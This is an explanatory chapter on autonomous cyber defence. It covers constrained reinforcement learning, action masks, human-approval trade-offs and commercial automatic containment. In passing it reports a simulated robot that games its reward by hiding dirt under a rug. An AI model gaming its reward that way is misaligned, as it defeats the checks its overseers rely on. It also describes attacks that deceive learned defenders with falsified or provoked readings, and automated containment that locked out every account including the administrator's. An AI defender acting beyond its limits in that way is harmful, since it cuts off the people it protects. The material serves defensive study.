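When the attacker could see 51 machines and used the strongest version of this method, it captured the critical server in almost every experiment. Without interference, the best defence kept the server safe and preserved 82 of the 100 machines. The attack also worked when the real defender used a different learning algorithm from the substitute, so keeping the algorithm secret would not have prevented it.

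Han and colleagues' countermeasure reverses the attacker's search. For each observation, the defender looks for a few readings to flip that would make its best action look as good as possible, then trains on the corrected observation. This reduced the share of experiments in which the server was compromised to less than 30% on average, even when the defender assumed the wrong number of false readings. When there was no attack, the correction usually did little harm. But checking every machine slowed training considerably, and a defender that adjusts observations to suit its preferred action might also dismiss a real warning.

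The attack assumes that the intruder can change the defender's readings directly. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) considers this unrealistic because an organisation can protect its logs cryptographically. The paper is more concerned about an intruder who uses machines they already control to make accurate logs misleading. The intruder would first work out which observations would mislead the defender, then find actions likely to produce them. For example, they could trigger misleading alerts about the order server by sending it real login attempts, which protecting the logs would not prevent.

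*Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) reports a small experiment with indirect deception. The defender protected a network of ten machines and could isolate a machine or move it to another network, including a decoy network for trapping intruders. Its reward penalised isolating or moving benign machines, but such a penalty helps only if the defender can tell which machines are benign. The defender performed worse when the attacker departed from its expected behaviour by adding actions that resembled ordinary activity.

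None of these experiments measured outages that an attacker deliberately provoked the defender into causing. Han and colleagues' attacker aimed to prevent the defender's best action, whatever the defender did instead. Provoked containment is still plausible, because the experiments show that false signs of compromise can change what a defender does. Researchers could test how serious the problem is by rewarding the attacker for every user-hour of service that the defender takes away, and training the two against each other.

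### An outage without an attacker

Automated containment has already caused large outages. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released an antivirus update that misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the software removed or quarantined the file, and many of the machines lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Technicians often had to repair them in person because they couldn't download the corrected update without a network connection.

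McAfee's software followed detection rules rather than a learned policy, so the incident is not evidence of how often learned defenders make such mistakes. The failure still resembles the ones in this section. A false sign of compromise on a critical component triggered an automatic response that did more damage than waiting would have done. It happened on many computers at once because they all used the same rule. Copies of one learned policy would also share their errors, and those errors would be harder to find than a faulty entry in a list of viruses.

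## Keeping cost and disruption within set limits

A penalty discourages disruption but doesn't limit it. If the wholesale company deducts one point per lost user-hour, the defender will still take the order server offline for two hours whenever the expected benefit exceeds 240 points. The company may prefer to allow at most 50 lost user-hours per incident and have the defender do the best it can within that limit.

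### A budget instead of a price

The formal version of this idea is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and reward, and gives each cost its own budget. The defender then needs a policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le B_k \;\text{ for every cost } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_k$ is the expected total of cost $k$ in an episode, and $B_k$ is its budget. Managers can set a budget in user-hours or rebuilds without deciding how many of them a captured server is worth. They can also set a budget that no useful policy could meet.

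A computer can solve the problem exactly if the model is small and known. Hammar and Stadler do this to decide when TOLERANCE, the replicated service described earlier, should add a replica. They minimize the average number of replicas while keeping the service correct for at least a chosen share of the time. The unknowns are $\rho(s,a)$, the share of time in which $s$ replicas are healthy and the system takes action $a$. The average number of replicas and the availability are both weighted sums of these shares, so the problem is a linear program. Standard software solved it within two minutes for systems with up to 2,048 nodes.

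The best policy may have to randomise. Suppose adding a replica whenever five or fewer are healthy gives 98% availability, and adding one at six or fewer gives 99.5%. If the company requires 99%, the lower threshold falls short and the higher one uses more replicas than necessary. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under mild conditions, a mix of two threshold policies is optimal. Here the system would add a replica with some fixed probability when exactly six are healthy. The mix guarantees the required availability as a long-run average, provided the model's probabilities for attacks and crashes are correct.

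### How a multiplier enforces the budget

CAGE-4 is far too large to solve this way. Deep learning methods usually fold the budgets into a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_k(\pi) - B_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ is a penalty per unit of cost, like the fixed weights in an ordinary reward, but the training program adjusts it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price. After each batch of episodes, the program compares the average cost $\hat J_k$ with the budget:

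$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat J_k - B_k)\big).$$

Silva uses this rule in CAGE-4 with a step size η of 0.01 and a budget of 50 restores per episode. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero and the defenders order 355.4 restores per episode, the average for Silva's graph-based defenders without budgets. The new multiplier is

$$0 + 0.01 \times (355.4 - 50) \approx 3.05,$$

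so each restore now loses about 3 extra points in training. PPO takes this into account by subtracting $\lambda_k$ times the advantage for cost $k$ from the advantage for reward.

If the defenders then cut their restores to 15.5 per episode, the next update lowers the multiplier by only 0.345. At that rate, the multiplier would take nine updates to return to zero, even though the defenders were well within budget the whole time. In the meantime they may learn to restore too little, and once the penalty has gone they may restore too much again. The textbook warns of this oscillation. One remedy is to set the multiplier using the current overrun and how fast it is changing, as well as the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the update as a feedback controller and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks.

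### Averages that hide outages

Suppose the company's defender takes the order server offline for two hours in one incident out of ten and disrupts nobody in the other nine. The outage loses 240 user-hours, but the average is 24 per incident, so the defender meets a budget of 50. The multiplier can't correct this, because a defender that lost 24 user-hours in every incident would produce the same update.

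A stricter rule applies the budget to the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst incidents. In the example, the worst 10% of incidents each cause 240 lost user-hours, nearly five times the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this gap for five standard methods on three simulated robot navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine combinations of method and task they report exceeded the budget even on average. The ninth averaged 19 against a budget of 25, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139, and it barely performed the task.

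Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including some that target the worst episodes directly. On a navigation task with many hazards, tightening the constraints drove performance towards zero, and the worst episodes still had costs more than five times the budget. On two simulated running tasks, several methods met the stricter limit without a collapse in performance. They suggest that the result depends on whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. Cyber defence may be closer to the navigation task, since intruders use the same machines and accounts as staff, but we can't tell from experiments on robots.

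### Ruling actions out

An *action mask* sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid o) = \frac{m(a)\,\pi(a \mid o)}{\sum_{a'} m(a')\,\pi(a' \mid o)},$$

where $m(a)$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one.

Most masks in cyber defence remove actions that are already impossible. Hicks and colleagues recommend such masks and note that designers can derive them from each action's preconditions. For example, a defender can reconnect a machine only if it is isolated. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024) reports higher average rewards from masking invalid actions in a simulator of industrial systems, and leaves safety-based masks to future work.

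A safety mask might forbid isolating the order server or rebuilding two servers at once. TOLERANCE relies on a limit of this kind, allowing at most a fixed number of replicas to recover at the same time. Hammar and Stadler have the software enforce this limit, so the recovery policy doesn't have to learn it. Their proof that the service stays correct depends on the limit.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows how a hard limit differs from a penalty. A simulated robot earned reward when a sensor no longer detected dirt, so it learned to cover dirt with a rug. A fixed penalty for covering dirt or failing to deliver it to the bin stopped the covering, but the robot still ended its final run holding one undelivered piece. Osei proves that a hard limit on such violations would bound the damage in every episode,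 but did not test one.

To cap a total, the mask has to check whether each action still fits. An action $a$ is allowed only if

$$C_t + c_{\max}(a) \le B,$$

where $C_t$ is the cost already incurred or committed and $c_{\max}(a)$ is the most the action could add. If the company has used 30 of its 50 user-hours, the defender can still block the accounts office for thirty minutes, which loses 20. It can't rebuild the order server, which loses 240. In fact, it could never rebuild that server under this budget, even with an intruder in full control of it. The cap also fails if $c_{\max}$ is wrong, for instance because a two-hour rebuild takes four.

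### A safety contract for CAGE-4

Silva combines learned multipliers with hard limits in what the study calls a safety contract. The five defenders in CAGE-4 share three budgets, each covering one episode of 500 steps:

| Budget | What counts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | Every restore | 50 |
| False positives | A restore ordered by a defender that sees no alerts | 10 |
| Firewall changes | Every block or unblock between zones | 20 |

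An episode meets the contract only if it stays within all three limits. Silva chose them as stress tests and expects organisations to set their own.

These counts are crude measures of disruption. Restoring a server counts the same as restoring a laptop. A restore is also not counted as a false positive if the defender sees an alert on any machine it monitors, so the defender could rebuild a clean server because of an alert on someone's workstation without adding to that count.

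Each defender converts its observation into a graph with a node for every machine, linked to a node for its subnet. A *graph attention network* then updates each node's description using its neighbours' descriptions, and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Averaging these descriptions produces a summary of 64 numbers. In the simpler versions, the summaries feed a value network that the five defenders share during training. In the full system, ACD³-GAT, each defender's policy also uses that defender's own summary.

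ACD³-GAT also tells the policy how much of each budget remains, keeps a memory of recent events, and gives extra weight to the worst episodes in training. Before carrying out an action, it compares the likely results of the alternatives, which Silva calls counterfactual screening:

1. It gives each machine a risk of 0.5 for a suspicious process and another 0.5 for a suspicious connection.
2. It applies an assumed effect for each type of action. A restore multiplies a machine's risk by 0.05 and a removal by 0.3, while blocking traffic cuts the rate of spread from 0.3 to 0.03.
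3. It lets the risk spread through the graph for two steps and computes a weighted average $\hat S$, in which servers count twice as much as user machines.
4. It ranks the allowed actions by $-\hat S - \sum_k \lambda_k \hat C_k - 0.1\,\hat U$, where $\hat C_k$ is the action's immediate cost and $\hat U$ is a small extra penalty for using up budgets.

Suppose a subnet has six servers and ten user machines, and one of the user machines shows both kinds of alert. If the defender does nothing, the risk spreads to the subnet node at 0.3 and to every other machine at 0.09, which gives a weighted average of 0.135. Blocking traffic lowers this average to 0.046 and restoring the machine lowers it to 0.007, so restoring ranks highest when the multipliers are zero.

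But the risk score cannot exceed 1, and a restore has a cost of 1 before multiplication. In this example, a multiplier of about 0.13 is enough to rank doing nothing above the restore. After the single update worked out earlier, the multiplier is 3.05, and no restore could rank above doing nothing. The multiplier therefore works almost like an on/off switch in the screening. Silva set the assumed effects by hand and advises recalibrating them for other networks.

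When the defenders have used up a budget, a fallback blocks any further action that would draw on it. ACD³-GAT switches to the best remaining type of action, or does nothing if no safe action is left. The defenders can still exceed the limit, because all five act at the same time. If they have ordered 49 restores and each then orders another, the total reaches 54.

### Within budget, but no better than doing nothing

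Silva's main results include these defenders:

| Defender | Average reward | Average reward, worst 10% | Episodes over restore budget | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0% | 0 |
| Acts at random | −5,149 | −6,737 | 100% | 426.1 |
| Simple alert rules | −8,124 | −10,456 | 100% | 115.9 |
| PPO, no graph or budgets | −3,937 | −6,226 | 100% | 316.2 |
| Graph-based, no budgets | −3,979 | −5,864 | 100% | 355.4 |
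| Graph-based, with budgets | −6,992 | −9,694 | 0.3% | 15.5 |
| ACD³-GAT | −8,144 | −11,074 | 13.8% | 48.2 |

Every learned defender without budgets exceeded the restore limit in every episode. With budgets, the simpler graph-based defenders exceeded it in 2 of 600 episodes. They also stayed within it in all 120 episodes on unseen network layouts, and in more than 99% of episodes when training lasted 50% longer.

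The restore counts probably include orders that never took effect, since Rice and colleagues found that CAGE-4 ignores orders given to a busy defender. A restore takes five steps, so completing 426 would take 2,130 of the five defenders' combined 2,500 steps. Defenders choosing at random would be unlikely to devote that much of their time to one type of action.

More seriously, doing nothing earned slightly more reward than the graph-based defenders with budgets, and much more than ACD³-GAT. It also did better in the worst episodes and never broke a budget. These defenders gave up reward without protecting the network any better than an idle one, though Silva argues that lower reward is necessary for a defender that an organisation could deploy. Silva also reports that they had few or no "catastrophic" episodes, defined by a high average level of alerts, but this is no evidence of protection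 because doing nothing had none either.

Short training may be part of the reason. The main runs lasted 200 episodes, which gave ACD³-GAT only 25 rounds of updates. Even the best learned defender here scored far below the contest's leading learned entry, which scored −193, although the scores aren't directly comparable because Silva's setup differs.

The study can't show whether the multipliers or the fallback kept the defenders within budget, because no version had only one of them. The two can also interfere with each other. If the fallback caps each episode at around 50 restores, the average hardly exceeds the budget, so the multiplier hardly rises. ACD³-GAT's average of 48.2 restores suggests that it often used nearly its whole budget and that the fallback did much to limit it.

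An extra screen is meant to act earlier. It uses the last eight steps to predict whether the defenders will exceed a budget within the next 100 steps, and rejects actions that look too risky. In a test of 100 episodes with one trained set of defenders, 5% exceeded the restore budget and 31% exceeded the firewall budget. Firewall changes averaged 105 per episode, against a limit of 20. Even if every other episode used its full allowance, the 31% that went over must have averaged about 295 changes. That is hard to reconcile with a screen designed to reject any action that would exceed a budget.

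Silva also trained an attacker against each finished set of defenders. Reward fell by up to 1,147 points for the graph-based defenders without budgets, 476 for those with budgets and 541 for ACD³-GAT. This may show that budgets make defenders more robust, but defenders that do very little also give an attacker less to exploit. The test didn't cover an attacker who targets the budget, for example by setting off false alerts until the defenders have used their 50 restores and then attacking.

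### Changing a trained policy at run time

Mujtaba and colleagues, at the company Kitware, leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust its choices during the attack. As described earlier, they blend the policy of their high-scoring PPO defender with a second one that favours three kinds of server left out of its reward:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o).$$

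The method combines the trained policy, $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, with a second policy, $\pi_{\text{align}}$, which has weight α. The second policy rates each action by how much it helps one chosen goal and makes highly rated actions more likely. The goal can be confidentiality (the authentication and database servers), integrity (the authentication and front-end servers) or availability (all three kinds). Staff can change α without retraining. An adaptive version sets α to 1 while the attacker is affecting a relevant server and to 0 otherwise. It reacts one step late because it has to observe the harm first.

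The alternative is *reward shaping*, which here means training a new defender with a bonus for each action that serves the goal. Mujtaba and colleagues compared the methods on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts and trained five defenders for each setting. The number of available actions rose from 178 to 673 across these networks.

The table shows the results for the availability goal against an attacker who targets the three kinds of server. "Harm" is a weighted measure of successful attacks on them, and lower is better:

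| | 16 hosts | 31 hosts | 46 hosts | 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, original PPO | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Harm, reward shaping (largest bonus) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Harm, half-and-half mix | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Harm, adaptive mix | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Reward, original PPO | −588 | −1,054 | −2,102 | −2,358 |
| Reward, reward shaping (largest bonus) | −1,146 | −2,513 | −2,974 | −2,938 |
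| Reward, adaptive mix | −1,842 | −5,353 | −11,206 | −17,074 |
| Reward, monitoring only | −3,199 | −5,483 | −8,343 | −9,248 |

On the two smaller networks, reward shaping protected the servers best and lost less of the original reward than the adaptive mix. Most of that protection disappeared at 46 hosts, and all of it at 61. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus becomes too rare or too diluted when the defender has many more states and actions to learn.

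The mixed policies protected the servers at every network size, but lost many points elsewhere. On the largest network, the adaptive defender lost nearly twice as many points under the original reward as a defender that only monitored. Availability is the hardest goal because it covers the most servers. For confidentiality and integrity, the adaptive defender's loss on that network was about twice that of the original PPO defender, but well below that of monitoring alone.

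### What the alignment score measures

Mujtaba and colleagues' main measure of success is the *alignment score*, the share of steps in which the defender picks an action that favours the goal. The original PPO defender scores 0 and the second policy alone scores 1, so a mix should score about

$$(1-\alpha) \times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha.$$

A half-and-half mix therefore scores about 0.5 almost by definition. The score measures how often the second policy was in control, not how well it protected the servers.

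This also makes the adaptive version's reported gain, about 0.52 against 0.51 for the half-and-half mix, nearly meaningless. The gain isn't consistent either, because the detailed results for the smallest network give the mix 0.52 or 0.53 against the attacker who targets the servers. The adaptive version did better on harm. For availability, it cut harm to 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the mix. Against attackers who took a direct route to the servers, it cut harm to between 0.13 and 0.17, compared with 0.21 to 0.28. For confidentiality and integrity against the less direct attacker, the two were about equal.

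A policy can get a perfect alignment score without reducing overall harm. On the largest network, the second policy alone scored 1.00 for integrity, but harm stayed at 0.61, the same as for the original PPO defender. This policy may have protected the servers it was responsible for while the attacker damaged others, since confidentiality makes up 60% of the harm measure. A defender retrained for confidentiality scored only 0.06 on the same network but reduced harm to 0.35.

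The score also has a more basic flaw as a measure of availability, because it credits the defender for restoring a compromised server even though the study describes a restore as one step of disrupted service. The harm measure doesn't correct for this because it counts only what the attacker does. A defender that restored the front-end server at every step could get excellent results on both measures while customers were unable to use the server. A better test of availability would count failed user requests, whether the attacker or the defender caused them.

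### What each method guarantees

| Method | What it guarantees | What that depends on | How to change priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a new reward | No limit on disruption | | Train again |
| Budget, solved exactly | Average cost within budget | A correct model | Solve again |
| Budget, learned multiplier | Nothing formal for neural networks | | Train again |
| Hard mask | No forbidden actions, or a total below a cap | Correct cost limits and reliable enforcement | Edit the rule |
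| Run-time mixing | A set influence for the second policy | | Change α |

Mixing two policies is a weak way to prevent a specific action, whereas masking the action rules it out. Suppose the original policy isolates the order server with a probability of 2% per step and the second policy never does. An equal mix lowers the probability to 1% per step, but over 200 steps there is still an 87% chance that the server is isolated at least once.

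The methods can complement each other. The wholesale company could mask the few actions it would never accept and train the defender with that mask in place, so that the defender learns to use the remaining actions well. During an incident, the company could then shift priorities by mixing in the second policy, applying the mask last so that this policy can't bring back a forbidden action.

None of these limits ensures that the defender protects the network, because doing nothing satisfies every limit on disruption. What the defender does when it reaches its budget therefore matters as much as the size of the budget. A defender that stops restoring machines after its fiftieth restore limits disruption, but it stops even if the attacker is about to reach the order server. The company could instead have an analyst decide whether the defender may exceed the budget.

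## Which actions need human approval

The intruder can keep working while the defender waits for an analyst to approve an action or let it exceed its budget. Asking for approval is worthwhile only if acting on the false alarms the analyst catches would do more harm than the intruder does during the wait.

### What a wait costs and saves

Let $p$ be the probability that the intrusion is real, $r$ the loss per minute while it continues and $d$ the delay in minutes. Let $D$ be the cost of needless containment and $q$ the chance that the reviewer recognises a false alarm. Approval is worth waiting for when

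$$p\,r\,d < (1-p)\,q\,D.$$

Suppose $p$ is 90%, the intruder does 1,000 euros of damage a minute, the reviewer catches 90% of false alarms, and needless containment costs 100,000 euros. A five-minute wait costs 4,500 euros on average and saves 9,000. A 20-minute wait saves the same amount but costs 18,000. The two sides balance at ten minutes, and that limit moves a long way when the inputs change:

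| Situation | p | Loss per minute | Cost of needless containment | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 minutes |
| Stronger evidence | 99% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 55 seconds |
| Faster attacker | 90% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 minute |
| One workstation | 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 3 seconds |
| Factory control server | 90% | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

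All of these numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out several important factors. One is that damage rarely grows at a steady rate. In the accounts office, the intruder did little harm between 09:06 and 09:11 but then reached the order server, so the next minute of delay could matter more than the previous five.

Reviewers also sometimes refuse a containment that the company needed. If they do this in 5% of real intrusions, and each refusal adds 80,000 euros of damage, the expected loss is 3,600 euros. The net benefit of the five-minute wait then falls from 4,500 euros to 900 euros.

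Workload affects the delay and the quality of the review. If twenty requests arrive together and one analyst spends five minutes on each, the last answer comes after 100 minutes. An analyst who hurries through them may catch only 40% of the false alarms, and then even a five-minute wait does more harm than the review prevents. An attacker who can set off alerts can create such a queue on purpose.

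The formula also needs an accurate value of $p$. In the earlier example of forged alerts about the order server, a defender that ignored the possibility of forgery was 95% confident when it should have been 49% confident. With the other values from the first row, 95% justifies a wait of less than five minutes, while 49% justifies more than an hour and a half. An overconfident defender would therefore skip a review that was badly needed.

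### Between full autonomy and approval of every step

In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber agency, published interim guidance on AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the guidance's three levels of autonomy. An agent may only make suggestions (human in the loop), act with a person approving each step (human on the loop), or act alone (human out of the loop). Many engineers instead use "on the loop" for a person who watches and can step in without approving anything.

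An organisation can set a different rule for each action instead of choosing one level for the whole defender. Several designs also reduce the harm from waiting for approval or from a mistake.

With **preapproved actions**, managers agree in advance what staff or software may do, on which machines and on what evidence. If this cuts the delay from 20 minutes to five because nobody has to find a director at night, the review in the example goes from a net loss of 9,000 euros to a net gain of 4,500. Testing the actions matters as much as approving them, because a block between the accounts office and the servers might also cut off the backups, and it's better to find that out before an attack.

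**Automatic blocks that expire** let the defender act at once while a person reviews the case. Suppose the 100,000 euros of harm from needless containment builds up evenly over two hours. A ten-minute block then costs about 8,300 euros if the alarm is false, or 830 on average, compared with 9,000 for leaving the intruder alone for the same ten minutes. This advantage disappears if the harm is immediate, as when interrupting a production line that takes a day to restart. Someone also has to decide whether the block should lift or renew if it expires before anyone has reviewed the case. Lifting it reconnects a machine that is probably compromised, while renewing it prolongs the outage.

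**Approval by criticality** asks for a person only where a mistake would be expensive. The NCSC has a framework for this, which Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports. It judges the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Applied to the wholesale company, it might lead to rules like these:

| Action | Main considerations | Possible rule |
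|---|---|---|
| Isolate an accounts workstation | One user, easy to reverse | Automatic, expires after an hour |
| Block the accounts office | 40 users, easy to reverse, side effects known if tested | Automatic for ten minutes, then an analyst decides |
| Isolate the order server | 120 users, lost sales | Preapproved for the analyst on duty |
| Rebuild the order server | 120 users for two hours, permanent loss of data without a backup | A manager approves |

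**Rollback** limits the harm of a mistake only once someone notices it, and it depends on tools and accounts that the containment may have cut off. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the British guidance also calls for an emergency shutdown of the agent. Shutting down a network defender doesn't necessarily undo its actions. If the company switches it off while it is blocking the accounts office, the office may stay blocked until someone lifts the rule by hand.

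### A commercial product that doesn't wait

Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product, already contains attacks without human approval. Its automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, then identifies the machines and accounts the attacker is using and contains them.

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
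| Contain device | Other protected machines refuse all traffic to and from the suspect machine |
| Isolate device (in preview) | The suspect machine drops most of its connections except those to security services, for a limited time |
| Contain user | Protected machines restrict the account's logins, file access and connections |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory |

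Microsoft recommends full automation for a group of machines. Even at the "semi" level, attack disruption acts without manual approval, according to Microsoft's instructions. To prevent that, the customer has to turn off automated responses for the group or exempt particular users, machines or addresses. Microsoft advises against such exemptions in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*.

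The product does take milder action on critical machines. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a blog analysis from May 2026, explains that full isolation applies only to workstations. On domain controllers, the servers that check logins, the software blocks particular ports and directions of traffic but leaves essential functions running. Critical machines are thus protected by a milder action instead of by a requirement for human approval.

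Staff can release an isolated machine or re-enable a disabled account, though Microsoft warns that the attack may resume if they do so before finishing the investigation. The trackr.live analysis notes that a laptop sending all its traffic through a company VPN can lose contact with Microsoft's security service once isolated, which might prevent staff from releasing it remotely.

None of this is a learned policy like the defenders in the CAGE challenges. Microsoft lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, and says they are meant to improve detection and make actions more precise. It doesn't mention reinforcement learning or training against a simulated attacker. The design looks more like a threshold policy, with the models supplying the belief. Its record in real companies is therefore evidence about automatic containment in general, but hardly any about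 policies that learn by trial and error.

Microsoft puts that confidence at 99% or higher, measured as its detectors' precision on production data. If the figure holds for a particular company, false alarms trigger at most about one in a hundred containments, and waiting for approval before isolating a workstation is very hard to justify. But the figure may not hold there, because the false-alarm rate also depends on what is normal in each customer's network, according to the trackr.live analysis. The analysis also notes that Microsoft hasn't published false-positive rates for the wider deployment.

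A learned defender would need a similar record before it could be given the same freedom. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its containments are wrong, an organisation would have to see about 300 correct ones in a row. Few companies have that many intrusions. Microsoft can pool data from its many customers, and it runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. A learned defender could also begin by making recommendations that analysts check. Fewer than half of KEEP's CAGE-4 restores are correct by its own criterion, which is far below 99%.

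### The case for more autonomy

People can't approve actions quickly enough if attacks take minutes, and attackers now have tools that work at that pace. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a report from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dated 30 November, describes attackers using frameworks such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which language models automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. As recently as September, Martin had reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches.

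CISA stresses in its alert that these frameworks use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. For containment, it advises designating authorised users who can carry out preapproved and tested actions during an incident, which shortens the delay while keeping a person involved. The alert neither recommends nor rules out letting software contain an attack by itself.

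The speed of attacks is less certain. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2023 took 79 minutes on average to move from the first compromised machine to another, and about seven minutes in the fastest cases. SANS compares this with a test in which an automated tool, NodeZero, gained full administrator rights in about 60 seconds. From such comparisons, it estimates that AI-driven attacks run about 47 times as fast as human ones.

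If losses rose in proportion, the longest worthwhile wait in the first example would shrink from ten minutes to 13 seconds. But the estimate compares tests of automated tools with field data on people, and the steps aren't all the same. SANS also reports an incident where an attacking agent issued around 20,000 commands and took four days to go from first reconnaissance to a full parallel attack. An intrusion can therefore leave time for people to intervene even when individual steps are very quick.

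The best-documented success for automatic isolation comes from a vendor, Microsoft, which describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. A malicious file used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code, and two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation 102 seconds later and completed it after 128 seconds, before any analyst had acted. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity.

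A person would have struggled to match that. Still, the maker selected this one case, and nobody can know how far the attacker would have got during a ten-minute review. The 128 seconds are also counted from the first alert. Part of Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may already have had access for up to 53 minutes by then.

### The case for caution

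Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. As Martin reports the argument, an attacker gets a clear sign of success, because an exploit either works or doesn't, but a defender often gets no such sign. This is the reward problem from the earlier sections, since a quiet network may mean that the defender stopped the attack, that there was no attack or that the intruder is hiding.

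A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad firewall rule can stop the business it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by their own defence. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and warns organisations not to rely on agentic defence yet.

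The argument is mostly one of principle, but part of it now has experimental evidence. Enriquez (2026), in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, tested whether an attacker could use automatic containment to cause an outage, which experiments on learned defenders had not measured. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a test network with 18 users and imitated a hands-on attacker across several accounts. Microsoft's software disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and left the domain inaccessible.

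High precision wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. The software may have had good grounds for disabling many of those accounts individually, but precision doesn't measure the effect of disabling them all. The loss of the administrator's account also shows why rollback can fail when it is most needed. It would be sensible to require human approval once the software has disabled a certain share of accounts, and to keep a well-protected emergency account that it can't disable. Enriquez likewise calls for limits based on privileges and effects on the whole system.

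The test network was small, and an attacker who can act through several accounts has already made substantial progress. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and adjust it selectively, because opting out materially increases their risk.

Automation can also confuse the people supervising it. Enriquez describes a real incident from spring 2025 in which a user typed a password into a phishing site. Microsoft's software disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't realise the restrictions were automatic, so they took them for signs of a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. A reviewer who can't tell containment from compromise is unlikely to catch many false alarms, so $q$ depends on how clearly the defender reports its own actions.

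The evidence for speed is strongest for single workstations, while the evidence for caution concerns actions that affect a whole organisation, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. They do conflict where both the attack and the containment would be very damaging. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, examine such a setting, the energy grid, and argue that existing rules assume people remain central to decisions. In these settings, changing the network beforehand helps most. CISA's alert recommends dividing networks into segments and giving accounts as few rights as possible. If machines in the accounts office had been unable to open an administrator's session on the order server, nobody would have had to decide at 09:11 whether to cut the server off.

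### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC warns against relying on agentic defence today, but it plans to build a national system of AI agents called Cyber Shield. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes pairs of agents, in which a red agent probes systems for weaknesses and a blue agent defends them. The organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents. The plan's six core functions range from automated scanning of British networks, which partly exists, to fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which does not. The NCSC gave no timeline and acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress.

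The two positions are compatible if Cyber Shield is given autonomy in stages, as its performance justifies it. The agency intends to test it first with defenders in government and critical sectors, and Martin reports that a research agenda on AI for cyber defence will look for ways to make autonomous actions safe. The agents would have to make reliable changes in real time and explain them, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. Neural-network policies trained by reinforcement learning are poorly suited to providing those explanations.

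Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the aim but doubted it would be achieved. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio expects old infrastructure and slow patching to keep defence below machine speed, and he questions whether public bodies can afford it. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration tests at CybaVerse, says weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems are common ways in. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, and both men work for companies that sell security products or services. Jepson's point affects which actions need approval, because an agent can't judge the harm of isolating a machine if the organisation has no reliable record of what that machine does.
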